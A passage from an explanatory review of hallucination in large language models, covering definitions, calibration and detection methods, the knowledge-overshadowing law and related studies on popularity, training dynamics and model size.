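# Hallucination in large language models: confident errors and designs that make uncertainty visible

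## What counts as a hallucination, and where a model's uncertainty can be read

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, sometimes make false statements without expressing doubt. Such a statement is called a hallucination. In one example, a user asks a model to name the mother of Afonso II, the third king of Portugal, and the model answers Queen Urraca of Castile. The right answer is Dulce of Barcelona. The reply is fluent, the name sounds right for a medieval queen, and nothing in the sentence prompts a reader to check it.

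If the model had instead written "I'm not certain, but the mother may have been Queen Urraca of Castile", the name would still be wrong, but the reader would have a reason to check it. Such wording is expressed uncertainty. A plain "I don't know" is also expressed uncertainty, and it is an abstention too, because the model declines to answer.

Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) argue in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* that hallucination and expressed uncertainty should be kept separate, and by their count most papers on the subject do not separate them. Current models are fluent nearly all the time, so fluency no longer distinguishes any particular class of error. Confidence does, and confident errors are more dangerous because they give the reader no sign that something may be wrong. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) likewise describe hallucinations as "confident, plausible falsehoods"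 in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*.

In this definition, "confident" describes the wording of an answer. A model can state a name without hedging even when its computation barely favored that name over another. Because the wording can hide this uncertainty, researchers look for an early warning, meaning a signal of likely error that is available before the answer starts or before the false claim is complete.

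### Wider uses of the word

Many authors count more than confident falsehoods. The Afonso example comes from a survey by Yue Zhang, Yafu Li and colleagues (2025), *Siren's Song in the AI Ocean*, which appeared in the journal *Computational Linguistics* and sorts hallucinations by what they conflict with:

- An input-conflicting hallucination departs from what the user supplied. A user asks for a summary of a passage about a friend named Hill, and the summary calls him Lucas.
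- A context-conflicting hallucination contradicts the model's own earlier text. An answer about the commissioner of the NBA, the American basketball league, begins with Adam Silver and later calls him Stern, the name of his predecessor.
- A fact-conflicting hallucination contradicts established knowledge, as Queen Urraca does.

A careful reader can catch the first two types from the text alone. Catching the third, which the survey focuses on, requires an outside source. Yue Zhang and colleagues also count every unverifiable statement as the third type, a choice they admit is debatable.

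Other definitions are broader. Alansari and Luqman (2025), in *Large Language Models Hallucination*, define hallucination as fluent text that is inaccurate or lacks outside support, so a true detail can qualify if it is not in the source document. Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025), in *HACK*, count any answer that differs from the reference answer in a question set, regardless of its tone. Error rates from these papers therefore cannot be compared directly with rates of confident falsehoods.

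Like the survey, *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing* (Yuji Zhang, Sha Li and colleagues, 2025) defines hallucination broadly, as "unfaithful or nonfactual statements". It proposes that one cause is a common fact displacing a rarer one that shares much of its wording or context. The two papers are easy to confuse because both are from 2025 and have a Zhang and a Li as their first two authors.

### How a model writes a sentence

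A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software around it then picks either the most probable token (greedy decoding) or a random one weighted by the probabilities (sampling). It adds that token to the text and runs the model again.

A language model processes text through a stack of layers. Each layer produces a list of numbers, called a hidden state, for each token, and the next layer transforms that list. The model computes the next-token probabilities from the final layer's hidden state, so every token it writes depends on many hidden states that the reader never sees.

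Developers train a model in two broad stages. In pretraining, they adjust its internal numbers until it predicts the next token well across trillions of tokens of text, much of it from the web, which produces a base model. In post-training, they train it further on examples of instructions and good responses, and on human judgments of which responses are better. This produces the instruction-tuned models that people chat with.

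The pretraining objective rewards a good prediction of what the text does next, and truth enters only so far as the training text is true. To get the probability of a whole answer, one multiplies the probabilities of its tokens, each computed in the light of the question and the tokens already written:

$$P(\mathbf{y}\mid\mathbf{x})=P(y_1\mid\mathbf{x})\times P(y_2\mid\mathbf{x},y_1)\times\cdots\times P(y_L\mid\mathbf{x},y_1,\dots,y_{L-1})$$

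Here $\mathbf{x}$ is the question, $\mathbf{y}$ the answer, $y_1$ its first token and $L$ its length in tokens. The quantity applies to one exact string of words, but different strings can state the same fact. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, point out that a model can name the capital of France as "Paris" or "It's Paris".

Two invented cases show what can go wrong. Suppose a model can answer the Afonso question in only three ways.

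| Answer | Probability, case A | Probability, case B |
|---|---|---|
| "Dulce" (true) | 0.30 | 0.06 |
| "It was Dulce" (true) | 0.30 | 0.04 |
| "Urraca" (false) | 0.40 | 0.90 |

In case A, the true answer has a total probability of 0.60, split between two phrasings. The false answer, "Urraca", is the most probable single string and also the most probable first token, so greedy decoding produces it. Adding up the probabilities of strings that mean the same thing would show that the true answer is more probable. In case B, almost all the probability is on the false answer, so grouping strings by meaning doesn't help.

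Case B happens in practice, even when the model can produce the right answer. When asked directly, Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, correctly named the polar bear as Greenland's national animal. When Simhi and colleagues added an instruction to be truthful and accurate before the question, the model switched to the Arctic fox. Across three models and several kinds of prompt, such switches affected roughly 3% to 14% of the questions that a model otherwise answered correctly and consistently.

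*Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues, 2025), an earlier paper from the same group, measured how much probability models assign to errors of this kind. It worded the prompt as a child asking for help with a school project and recorded the probability of the first answer token. About 20% of hallucinations had a probability of at least 0.5 in the base version of Mistral 7B and at least 0.9 in the instruction-tuned version. First-token probability is a crude measure, but confident errors also appeared under two other measures of certainty. The results show that hallucinations do not always have low probability, but the models were small and date from 2024, so the percentages should not be applied to current systems.

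### Four places to look for uncertainty

Kang, Bakman and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, sort detection methods by the source of the signal they use and record how much access to the model each one needs. The timing in the last column follows from how a model generates text.

| Place | What a method reads | Access needed | When the signal exists |
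|---|---|---|---|
| The words | Hedges in the answer, or a confidence score the model gives on request | The text only | With the answer or after it |
| The token probabilities | How probable each chosen token was | Probabilities, which many commercial services withhold | As each token appears |
| Repeated answers | How far several answers to one question agree | The text only, but several runs | After several full answers |
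| The hidden states | Patterns in the numbers inside the layers | The model itself | From the moment the model has processed the question |

A model's words are the easiest place to look for its uncertainty, but they are also the easiest to misread. A model that produces a false answer can produce a false rating of that answer in the same way, and Yue Zhang and colleagues report that models tend to overstate their confidence when a user asks for it. Comparing repeated answers to the same question avoids the need for self-assessment, but it assumes that a model without a firm basis for an answer will give different ones on different runs. That assumption fails in case B, where nine runs in ten would return "Urraca".

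Of the four, only hidden states can provide a warning before the model has written anything. The usual tool is a probe, a small classifier that researchers train to predict errors from the hidden states. Training a probe requires answers already marked right or wrong, and the probe may pick up features peculiar to the training questions. Van Dijk (2026), in *Detecting Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Internal Attention Divergence Signals*, notes that hidden-state probes often perform poorly on tasks and datasets they weren't trained on.

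### Calibration

Calibration is the agreement between a model's stated or computed confidence and the share of its answers that are correct. If a model attaches 80% confidence to each of 100 answers and 80 are correct, it is well calibrated at that level. If only 60 are correct, it is overconfident by 20 percentage points. Even in the calibrated case, 20 answers are wrong, and they are hallucinations if the model writes them as plain statements without showing its 80% confidence.

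The standard summary is expected calibration error. One sorts $N$ answers into bins $B_m$ by confidence, takes the gap between accuracy and average confidence in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighted by the number of answers in the bin:

$$\mathrm{ECE}=\sum_{m}\frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m)-\mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

If we add another 100 answers at 60% confidence to the 60-correct group above, and 60 of the new answers are correct, the error is 0.10, because the original half has a gap of 0.20 and the new half has none.

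Nakkiran and colleagues sampled many answers to each question from a model, grouped them by meaning and took the share of answers in the largest group as the model's confidence. Base models that answered in a word or a sentence were reliably calibrated across four question sets, although nobody had trained them to be.

The paper's proposed explanation starts from the training objective. If a model put 70% of its probability on answers that were right only 60% of the time, shifting some probability away from those answers would improve its predictions, and pretraining should make such an easy improvement. But to make this shift, the model must be able to estimate which meaning its answer will have before it writes the first token. The paper proves one of the argument's three steps in full and weaker versions of the other two. If the explanation is right, a base model's hidden states contain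 a usable estimate of confidence at the very start of an answer.

Post-training damages the agreement between a model's confidence and its accuracy. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) compared the base and instruction-tuned versions of six open models, with 4 to 70 billion parameters, on multiple-choice questions from 57 subjects. On average, post-training raised accuracy by 3.7 percentage points but also raised expected calibration error by 0.131. The chat format, which marks off the user's turns from the model's, raised the error by another 0.027. The increase from post-training varied widely between models. It was about 0.02 for the larger Llama model and 0.32 for the smallest Gemma model.

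The same team then showed each model a question with a proposed answer and asked how likely the answer was to be correct. They placed the same answer in either the model's turn or the user's. Average confidence was 0.16 to 0.27 higher when the answer was in the model's turn, depending on how the researchers asked for the estimate. Since the wording was identical, the extra confidence cannot be evidence about whether the answer was true.

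### Missing knowledge and ambiguous questions

A model can have low confidence because it lacks the fact (epistemic uncertainty) or because the question allows several good answers (aleatoric uncertainty). "Who was the mother of King Afonso of Portugal?" is a question of the second kind, because Portugal had several kings of that name. A model that has every relevant fact might name a different woman on each run, each the mother of a different King Afonso. *Uncertainty as Feature Gaps* (2025) also describes how a model can have the answer and still vary its replies because the question is ambiguous.

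Kang and colleagues give the usual way to separate the two on paper. Entropy measures how spread out a set of probabilities is, and total entropy splits into an aleatoric and an epistemic part:

$$H\bigl(p(y\mid \mathbf{x},\mathcal{D})\bigr)=\mathbb{E}\bigl[H\bigl(p(y\mid \mathbf{x},\mathbf{w})\bigr)\bigr]+I(y,\mathbf{w}\mid \mathbf{x},\mathcal{D})$$

Here $\mathcal{D}$ is the training data and $\mathbf{w}$ is one of the many versions of the model that those data would allow. Suppose two versions are equally credible. If one always answers "Dulce" and the other always answers "Urraca", neither version's answers vary, and the uncertainty is entirely epistemic because it lies in which version to believe. If both versions answer "Dulce" half the time and "Urraca" half the time, the uncertainty is entirely aleatoric.

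The combined output is an even split in both cases. A user normally has one version, so the split alone does not show whether the model is missing a fact or the question is missing a detail. *Mind the Ambiguity* (2026), a paper on medical question answering, cites earlier evidence that uncertainty methods that work on clear questions perform significantly worse on ambiguous ones.

### Scoring a detector

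Most papers evaluate a detector by its AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer gets a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen incorrect one. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and a value of 1 means that every correct answer scores higher than every incorrect one.

A model can have good calibration and a poor AUROC, or the reverse. A model that attaches 80% to every answer and is right 80% of the time has perfect calibration, but its AUROC is 0.5 because every answer gets the same score. A model that attaches 99% to its correct answers and 95% to its wrong ones is badly overconfident, but its AUROC is 1 because every correct answer scores higher than every wrong one. The loss of calibration in post-training therefore does not by itself rule out a good detector.

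A detector with a high AUROC may still not give usable warnings. Someone must choose the score below which it flags a statement, and that choice sets the false alarm rate, the share of correct statements flagged as wrong. Suppose a model makes 1,000 statements, 50 of them false, and the detector has a false alarm rate of 10%. It will flag 95 correct statements, so even if it catches all 50 errors, most of its warnings will be mistaken.

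## How common facts displace rarer ones: the 2025 account of Zhang et al.

Mistakes in the training text can explain some hallucinations, but Yuji Zhang and colleagues start from a case where models produced false statements even though their training data contained only factual ones.

Zhang et al. open with a question about a famous singer in North Korea. Hyon Song-wol is a correct answer, but a model may instead name Kim Jong Un, the country's leader. This can happen even if no training sentence calls him a singer, as long as many true sentences connect him with North Korea, such as "Kim Jong Un was born in North Korea", and few connect a singer with it. The words "North Korea" then make his name so likely that the word "singer" barely affects the answer.

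The same group introduced the term knowledge overshadowing in *Knowledge Overshadowing Causes Amalgamated Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2024). They described such errors as amalgamations because each combines parts of true statements into a false one. The 2025 paper adds a law meant to predict how often they occur.

### Measuring displacement

Zhang et al. compare two sets of training statements. The popular set has $m$ statements that lead to the answer $Y_a$. The rare set has $n$ statements that lead to a different answer, $Y_b$, and $m$ is larger than $n$. All the statements share the words $X_{\text{share}}$, but each also has distinctive words, $x_a$ in the popular set and $x_b$ in the rare one. In the North Korean example, the shared words are "A famous … in North Korea is", the distinctive word is "singer", and $Y_a$ is Kim Jong Un.

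Displacement occurs when the model receives a prompt from the rare set and gives the popular answer. The frequency of this is the hallucination rate, HR. The recall rate, RR, is the frequency with which the model gives the popular answer to prompts where that answer is right. The paper's main measure, the relative hallucination rate, divides the first by the second:

$$R=\frac{\mathrm{HR}}{\mathrm{RR}}=\frac{p(Y_a\mid X_{\text{share}}\odot x_b)}{p(Y_a\mid X_{\text{share}}\odot x_a)}$$

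The symbol $\odot$ means inserting the distinctive words into the shared ones. Suppose a model gives the popular answer to 80 of 100 popular prompts and to 24 of 100 rare prompts. Then $R = 0.24/0.80 = 0.30$. If the model had learned the popular facts less well and answered only 40 of the popular prompts correctly, the same 24 errors would give an $R$ of 0.60.

$R$ counts only one kind of error. If the model answered the singer question with an invented name, the answer would be false but would not change $R$. A hedged answer such as "possibly Kim Jong Un" would count the same as a flat assertion.

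Two further quantities describe the training data and the prompt. Relative popularity is the ratio of the two sets' sizes, $P=m/n$. Relative length compares the whole prompt with its distinctive part:

$$L=\frac{\mathrm{len}(X_{\text{share}})+\mathrm{len}(x_b)}{\mathrm{len}(x_b)}$$

The singer question has six shared words and one distinctive word, so $L=(6+1)/1=7$. A longer prompt with only one distinctive word has a higher $L$.

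$P$ compares how often two sets of statements appear in the training data, not how rare a fact is overall. It is 100 for a fact that appears 1,000 times against a rival that appears 100,000 times, and also for a fact that appears once against a rival that appears 100 times. Yuji Zhang and colleagues stress that even facts that are not rare can be displaced by more dominant ones. Later papers sometimes blur this difference. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026), a paper on estimating the size of undisclosed models from what they know, cites the law in support of testing models on obscure facts, although an obscure fact has a high $P$ only if it has a much more common rival.

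### The logarithmic law

The law states that $R$ rises in a straight line with the logarithm of relative popularity, relative length and model size, $S$:

$$R(P)=\alpha\log\frac{P}{P_c},\qquad R(L)=\beta\log\frac{L}{L_c},\qquad R(S)=\gamma\log\frac{S}{S_c}$$

The constants $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ set the slopes, and $P_c$, $L_c$ and $S_c$ are the points where each line reaches zero. The researchers fitted each equation while holding the other two variables fixed. The paper gives no formula for what happens when popularity and length rise together.

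An invented example shows how the law works. Suppose $R$ is 0.3 at $P=5$ and 0.6 at $P=50$. A tenfold increase in $P$ has added 0.3, so with logarithms to base 10, $\alpha$ is 0.3 and $P_c$ is 0.5. At $P=100$ the law predicts

$$R(100)=0.3\times\log_{10}\frac{100}{0.5}\approx 0.69$$

Doubling the imbalance from 50 to 100 therefore adds only 0.09.

In this example the law predicts an $R$ of 1 at a $P$ of about 1,080 and more than 1 beyond that. $R$ can exceed 1 only if the model gives the popular answer more often to the wrong prompts than to the right ones, so the line must flatten somewhere. Results in the group's 2024 paper reach that limit. On random-token data, Mistral 7B had a rate of 74.3% at $P=10$ and 88.1% at $P=25$. A straight line through these two points predicts 98.5% at $P=50$, close to the measured 99.8%. At $P=100$ it predicts 109%, but the measured rate was 100%.

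The 2025 paper reports much lower rates on the same kind of data, from about 20% to 60% over a similar range of $P$. The constants are therefore specific to one set-up and must be refitted for another.

### The experiments

Yuji Zhang and colleagues built statements from random tokens so that they could control exactly how often each fact appears. The tokens have no meaning, so a model's prior knowledge can't interfere. They varied $P$ from 2 to 100, $L$ up to 100, and model size from 160 million to 13 billion parameters, changing one variable at a time and keeping $P$ and $L$ at 5 when they weren't being varied. For each value of $P$, they built 100 different pairs of popular and rare sets. In all three series, the measured rates lay close to a straight line when plotted against the logarithm of the variable being changed.

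Two details of this experiment are unclear. The preprint gives the size of the synthetic data as 19.6 million tokens in its text and 1.96 million in a table, and the published version repeats both figures. The appendix lists 118,000 samples, or about 166 tokens per sample with the larger figure and 17 with the smaller. The paper also describes the models as trained from scratch, but its appendix refers to fine-tuning Llama 2 7B on the synthetic data, which means further training an already trained model. If some models started from their released weights, the models being compared would differ in training history as well as size.

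A second series of experiments fine-tuned released models on ordinary English sentences about invented facts. In one set, the answer is "Dubai" for five events and "Istanbul" for a sixth, in which a company called Majorette moves its headquarters. The researchers checked whether the model answered "Dubai" to the Majorette question. Other tasks concerned dates, gender, negation, the order of events, altered proverbs and arithmetic. For the arithmetic task, the fine-tuning data contained many wordings of "8 is less than 11" and a few of "9.8 is greater than 9.11".

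Using invented facts keeps a model's earlier knowledge from affecting the test, but it also makes the training data harder to call true. The Majorette sentence describes a move from Paris to London, so "Istanbul" is the right answer only because the training data pairs it with that sentence. The data contains no contradictions, but this is a weaker condition than being true.

The researchers used the law they had fitted on random tokens to predict the rates in the fine-tuned models. The predictions were off by an average of 8.0% of the actual rate. If the actual rate was 50%, an error of that size would mean a prediction of 46% or 54%.

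This result is better evidence for the logarithmic shape than for prediction from a single formula. The charts for the location and negation tasks cover the same range of model sizes, with $P$ and $L$ nominally at 5 in both. The values run from about 15% to 35% in one chart and from about 35% to 60% in the other. No single line fits both, which suggests that the researchers set at least one constant separately for each task.

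The prediction also requires knowing $P$ and $L$ in advance, which the researchers did because they had written the data. For facts in web text, someone would have to find every sentence that supports each rival answer, in every wording, and the paper leaves that problem open. The claim that one can estimate hallucination rates before training therefore applies, for now, only to designed datasets.

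To check their findings against real text, the researchers tested OLMo 7B, an open model whose training corpus, Dolma, is public. They gave it five prompts and counted how often the competing combinations appeared in the corpus. When they asked for outstanding female AI scientists, the model correctly named Fei-Fei Li but also listed Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio, who are men. The corpus contained 431 mentions of the common combination and none of the rare one. When they asked who was *not* a theoretical physicist known for the theory of relativity, the model answered Albert Einstein. For that prompt, the common combination appeared only 1.6 times as often as the rare one.

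Five hand-picked prompts can show that the pattern occurs in a model trained on web text, but they cannot test the law, because the paper reports neither an error rate for any of them nor how often the model gets similar prompts right.

The paper also gives a few examples from chatbots of the time, where the researchers could change only the length of the prompt. When they told GPT-4o that they had put a dead cat in Schrödinger's box and asked how likely it was to be alive, it answered 0%. When they used a longer description that listed the dead cat among the box's other contents, it answered 50%, as in the well-known thought experiment, where the cat starts out alive.

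### What the theory covers

Yuji Zhang and colleagues suggest that displacement is a side effect of generalization, the ability to apply a learned pattern to new cases. The model learns that statements with these shared words end in the popular answer, and it extends the pattern to the exceptions. In support they derive a generalization bound, an upper limit on how often a trained model will go wrong on new examples of the kind it learned from. In simplified notation, the bound is

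$$\mathrm{Err}_A\;\lesssim\;\widehat{\mathrm{Err}}_A+2\mu\,\widehat{\mathfrak{R}}_A+\sqrt{\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{2m}}$$

The left side is the expected error on new statements of the popular type. The first term on the right is the error on the popular statements in the training data. In the second term, $\widehat{\mathfrak{R}}_A$ measures how well models of this kind could fit pure noise, and $\mu$ measures how sensitive the training objective is to changes in the model's output. Zhang et al. argue that $\mu$ shrinks as $L$ grows. The last term depends on the number of popular statements, $m$, and on $\delta$, the accepted chance that the bound fails. With $\delta=0.05$, this term is 0.55 for 5 popular statements and 0.12 for 100.

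So more popular statements and longer shared text both tighten the limit on error for the popular facts. The formula does not include the rare statements. The mathematics therefore does not imply that a model that generalizes well on popular facts will apply the popular answer to rare prompts. That step is an interpretation, since a model could in principle learn a rule together with its exceptions, as people do with irregular verbs.

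The bound also does not support the claim about model size. Zhang et al. treat everything except $m$ and $L$ as constant, but a larger model can usually fit noise better, which would loosen the bound.

The 2024 paper gives more direct evidence for this interpretation. It measured how strongly different training examples pushed a model's internal numbers in the same direction, which is known to correlate with good generalization. This agreement rose and fell with the hallucination rate. Stronger weight decay, a standard technique for improving generalization, raised both. These are correlations, but they involve the errors on rare facts themselves.

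### Displaced facts and facts not yet learned

Displacement can disappear as training continues, which makes the theory less convincing. In *Pierce the Mists, Greet the Sky*, Huang, Yan and colleagues (2025) tracked the same ratio through training using their PhantomCircuit framework. They trained four Pythia models, a family of open research models, from scratch on random-token statements. After each pass through the data, they tested 500 popular and 500 rare prompts. The ratio often rose to nearly 100% early in training and then fell to 0%. $P$ and $L$ stayed the same throughout each run, so they cannot explain the fall.

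The proposed explanation is that training adjusts a model to reduce its total loss, which measures how badly the model predicts the training text. Suppose every statement begins with the same loss. With five popular statements to one rare one, the rare statement contributes a sixth of the total. At 100 to one, it contributes about 1%. Early adjustments therefore mostly improve predictions of the popular statements. If the loss on each of the five popular statements then falls to a fiftieth of its starting value while the rare one's loss stays the same, the rare statement accounts for 91% of the remaining loss, and further training mostly improves predictions of that statement. Huang and colleagues measured this share and found that rare statements began to recover as it approached its peak.

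These results limit the logarithmic law to an intermediate stage of training, because once $R$ has fallen to zero at every value of $P$, it no longer varies with $P$. Yuji Zhang and colleagues report that they trained their models until they converged, yet they found rates of up to about 60%. The two teams used similar data and the same learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment, but they may have stopped training at different points.

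A higher $P$ even sped up the recovery in the PhantomCircuit runs. This was partly because the total number of tokens was fixed, so a higher $P$ left fewer different rare facts to learn. More data slowed the recovery. Huang and colleagues conjecture that the vast and varied data used to train real models prolong displacement, because so many rare facts get too little training. Their datasets had at most 26 million tokens, so this remains a guess about models trained on trillions.

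They also examined the models' attention heads, which carry information from earlier tokens to the current one. In a five-token prompt, a head that spread its attention evenly would give each token 0.2. Heads that gave more than 0.2 to the distinctive token appeared as displacement faded, and some of them disappeared as it grew. In one model, a head in layer 5 picked out the distinctive token, and the right answer overtook the popular one at that layer. When the researchers removed connections that contributed little, a fine-tuned model that had been giving the popular answer produced the right one.

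Low attention to the word that matters could serve as a warning, but using it requires knowing which word that is. Yuji Zhang and colleagues propose to find it by removing words from the prompt one at a time, and then to correct the answer by adjusting the token probabilities. The evidence on attention so far comes from small models, mostly trained on meaningless tokens.

$R$ alone cannot show whether a model knew a fact but failed to use it or never learned it, because the popular answer can appear in both cases. Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, told the two cases apart by also asking the models about the facts separately. Each of their 2,925 questions describes a scientist in terms that fit two similar people, then adds a fact that rules one of them out. The researchers tested GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2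 without web access, each at two levels of reasoning effort. Error rates ranged from 2.5% to 37.2%.

For each question, the researchers also asked two separate factual questions, one about each candidate. Depending on the model and setting, 36% to 80% of the errors came on questions where the model had answered both factual questions correctly. When the prompt included both scientists' profiles, the models made no errors in six of the eight settings. The models often had the relevant facts but failed to apply them when two candidates competed, which is the kind of failure the overshadowing account describes.

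In every setting, however, models made fewer errors when the wrong candidate was the more famous one, by a score based on Wikipedia page views, page length and links. For GPT-5.2 at high effort, the error rate was 8.2% in those cases and 13.5% in the others. This rules out the simple idea that models just prefer famous names. Hu and colleagues suggest that models are misled by a specific association, such as that between a person and an award, rather than by fame in general. That explanation is compatible with the law, because $P$ counts statements that share a particular context. The team could not examine the models' training data, so it could not measure $P$.

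For obscure facts, missing knowledge seems to play a larger part. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) examined wrong answers that a model had given a probability of at least 0.95, and ranked the first token of the right answer among all the tokens the model could have written. If one more probable answer had merely displaced the right one, the right token should usually rank just behind it. On questions about little-known subjects, however, its median rank was 42 for Mistral 7B and 16 for a Qwen model with 8 billion parameters, and it was outside the top 100 in about 35% of the Mistral cases and 19% of the Qwen cases. For well-known subjects, the right answer was much nearer the top.

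### Why a displaced fact may leave no sign of doubt

The overshadowing account does suggest why such errors can sound certain. Yuji Zhang and colleagues describe displacement as one probability distribution turning into another. The model should compute its answer from the shared words and the distinctive word together, but it ends up with nearly the same probabilities as it would from the shared words alone:

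$$P(\,\cdot\mid X_{\text{share}}\odot x_b)\;\rightarrow\;P(\,\cdot\mid X_{\text{share}})$$

If this happens completely, the model treats "a famous singer in North Korea" as if it were "a famous person in North Korea". It then assigns a high probability to "Kim Jong Un", as it would for the second phrase, and nothing in the output shows that the word "singer" had no effect. Repeating the question would mostly produce the same name, as in case B of the earlier table.

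The paper does not measure whether the errors look like this. $R$ is an average over many facts, so different patterns can produce the same value, and the law does not distinguish between them. An $R$ of 0.5 could mean that the model always gives the rival answer for half of the rare facts and the correct answer for the other half, or that it gives each answer half the time for every fact. Comparing repeated answers would reveal the uncertainty at once in the second case, but would reveal nothing in the first.

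Yuji Zhang and colleagues' law has no term for confidence, and they did not test whether the probabilities of the wrong answers were high or low, how often the models hedged, or whether stated confidence matched accuracy. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, nevertheless attributes to the law the prediction that errors increase for less popular facts while the model's confidence does not fall in proportion. That prediction may well be true, and the high-probability errors that Simhi and colleagues found are consistent with it.

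The account also doesn't explain why models state a name without hedging even when they only weakly favor it. A separate cause is training that rewards a guess over an "I don't know." Facts that appear only once in the training text pose another statistical problem, even when no more common fact competes with them.

### Whether larger models displace more

Yuji Zhang and colleagues argue in a 2025 paper that larger models compress their training data more efficiently, which favors dominant patterns over exceptions. In their example, a model with 7 billion parameters correctly names Hyon Song-wol when asked for a North Korean singer, while one with 13 billion names Kim Jong Un.

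The evidence for an effect of model size is weaker than the evidence for an effect of popularity, partly because the comparison mixes model families that differ in design as well as size. The larger models also received 16 times as many adjustments in each pass through the data. According to the appendix, GPT-J 6B, Mistral 7B and Llama 2 7B processed one example per adjustment, while the Pythia and Phi models processed 16.

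Comparing models within one family avoids the first of these problems, and the 2024 paper includes such a comparison for Pythia. Averaged over four popularity levels from 10 to 100, the relative rate was 77.3% for the 160-million-parameter model, 78.4% for the 1.4-billion model and 82.1% for the 2.8-billion model. That increase is small, given that the largest model is more than 17 times the size of the smallest. At $P=100$ the order reversed, with 95.8% for the smallest model and 92.7% for the largest.

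The PhantomCircuit experiments help explain why such comparisons are unstable. Larger models reached a high rate of displacement earlier in training, but they stayed there for a shorter time and recovered faster. A larger model can therefore look worse than a smaller one if researchers stop training early, and better if they stop late.

Studies find that larger models are clearly better at ordinary recall. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* recounts a 2023 result by Kandpal and colleagues, who found that accuracy on rare facts rose steadily with the logarithm of model size. In *Predictable Confabulations*, Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026) extended this to newer models and included topic frequency, using "confabulations" to mean errors in recalling facts. They asked 38 models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics and checked the resulting 8,913 references with an automated service.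 Each reference's score combined whether it was real with whether it was relevant.

For 16 of the models, with 1 to 405 billion parameters, the team fitted an S-shaped curve:

$$\text{quality}=\sigma\bigl(1.48\log_{10}N+0.46\log_{10}F-5.19\bigr),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here $N$ is the number of parameters in billions, and $F$ is the number of works on the topic in OpenAlex, a catalog of scholarly publications. $F$ is a proxy for the topic's frequency in training data. For a topic with 10,000 works, the curve gives a quality of 0.12 for a model with 8 billion parameters, 0.35 for one with 70 billion and 0.62 for one with 405 billion. For a topic with a million works, the values for the same three models are 0.25, 0.57 and 0.81. Because the curve is S-shaped, it has a floor and a ceiling, which the overshadowing law lacks.

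Model size and topic frequency together explained 60% of the variation in quality. Larger models also recalled less prominent papers. The correct references from Llama 3.1 8B had a median of 2,419 citations, compared with 806 for the 405B version. Some of the clearest cases of a common item crowding out others came from the smallest models. Eight of the nine political science references from Llama 3.2 1B were to the same book, Robert Dahl's *Polyarchy*, with different years.

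The study is observational and covers one kind of fact in one language. Its first author co-founded the checking service, though the service never accepted a fabricated reference in a comparison with human reviewers. The prompt also asked for a list without commentary, so the models had no opportunity to express doubt.

Smith and colleagues measured how much of what a model recalls is correct. Yuji Zhang and colleagues measured how often one particular wrong answer replaces the right one. Both can increase at once, as in this invented comparison of a small and a large model on the same 100 rare questions:

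| | Small model | Large model |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 10 | 50 |
| Popular rival's answer | 20 | 40 |
| Some other wrong answer | 70 | 10 |
| Recall rate on the popular facts | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| Relative hallucination rate $R$ | 0.25 | 0.40 |

The large model gives five times as many right answers and makes far fewer errors overall, yet its $R$ is higher because its remaining errors are mostly plausible ones, while the small model often gives neither the right answer nor the plausible wrong one. An increase in $R$ with size would therefore not show that larger models have learned fewer rare facts or make more false statements.

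A third measure is how the error rate changes over a long answer. In *Reliability Scales Inversely*, Chakrabarti (2026) had 11 models from three families, with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, write long factual texts, and used Claude with web search to check the individual claims. On one set of open-domain questions, the estimated share of unsupported claims from the smallest Qwen3 model started at 63% and rose by a relative 14% by the end of an answer. For the largest Qwen3 model, it started at 11% and rose by a relative 153%.

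The larger model deteriorated much faster but was still more accurate at the end. Multiplying the figures gives a final error rate of roughly 72% for the small model and 28% for the large one. The paper's opening claim that bigger models are less reliable is true only of how fast they deteriorate.

The paper's most striking figure, a 39-fold growth in deterioration, is also partly due to a ceiling on the error rate. It comes from a set of biographies on which the smaller of the two models compared started with an error rate of 90%, which could rise by at most 11%, to 100%. This objection applies less to the open-domain result, because there the small model could have become much worse but did not.

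The deterioration occurs partly because errors lead to more errors. In the smallest Qwen3 model, a claim was 1.08 times as likely to be false after a false claim as after a true one, compared with 1.71 times in the model with 8 billion parameters. Here too the larger model made fewer errors in absolute terms. After a true claim, its next claim was false 29% of the time, compared with 74% for the smallest model.

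Chakrabarti traced these chains by comparing each model with a stronger one. For every candidate token, the study took $\delta$, the logarithm of the ratio between the two models' probabilities, and split its average square into two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}[\delta^2]=\bigl(\mathbb{E}[\delta]\bigr)^2+\mathrm{Var}[\delta]$$

The first part reflects the average disagreement between the models, and the second reflects how much the disagreement varies across candidate tokens. Both shrank as models grew, but the second shrank more slowly, so its share rose from 31% at 1.7 billion parameters to 49% at 14 billion. When the study used the stronger model to reduce this variation during writing, while keeping the average disagreement the same, unsupported claims in the rest of the answer fell by 35% to 74% in six models. The method requires a stronger model running alongside, and some of the improvement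 may come from that model's greater knowledge, since its probabilities determine which tokens get less weight.

The timing of the signals matters for early warning because they fade. At the start of a false claim, the model's token probabilities spread out more, and its disagreement with the stronger model grew. The spread lost half of its increase within one token, while the disagreement took three to five tokens. A score based on how much repeated answers differ in meaning was also about 30% lower for the later false claims in a chain than for the first, although there were almost four times as many later ones.

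## Predicting a displaced fact before the answer is written

The overshadowing law can forecast an error rate for a class of questions, but not whether a particular answer is likely to be wrong. For that, Yuji Zhang and colleagues propose a separate test that checks whether the model is ignoring a word in the prompt. The test needs no information about the training data.

### The masking test

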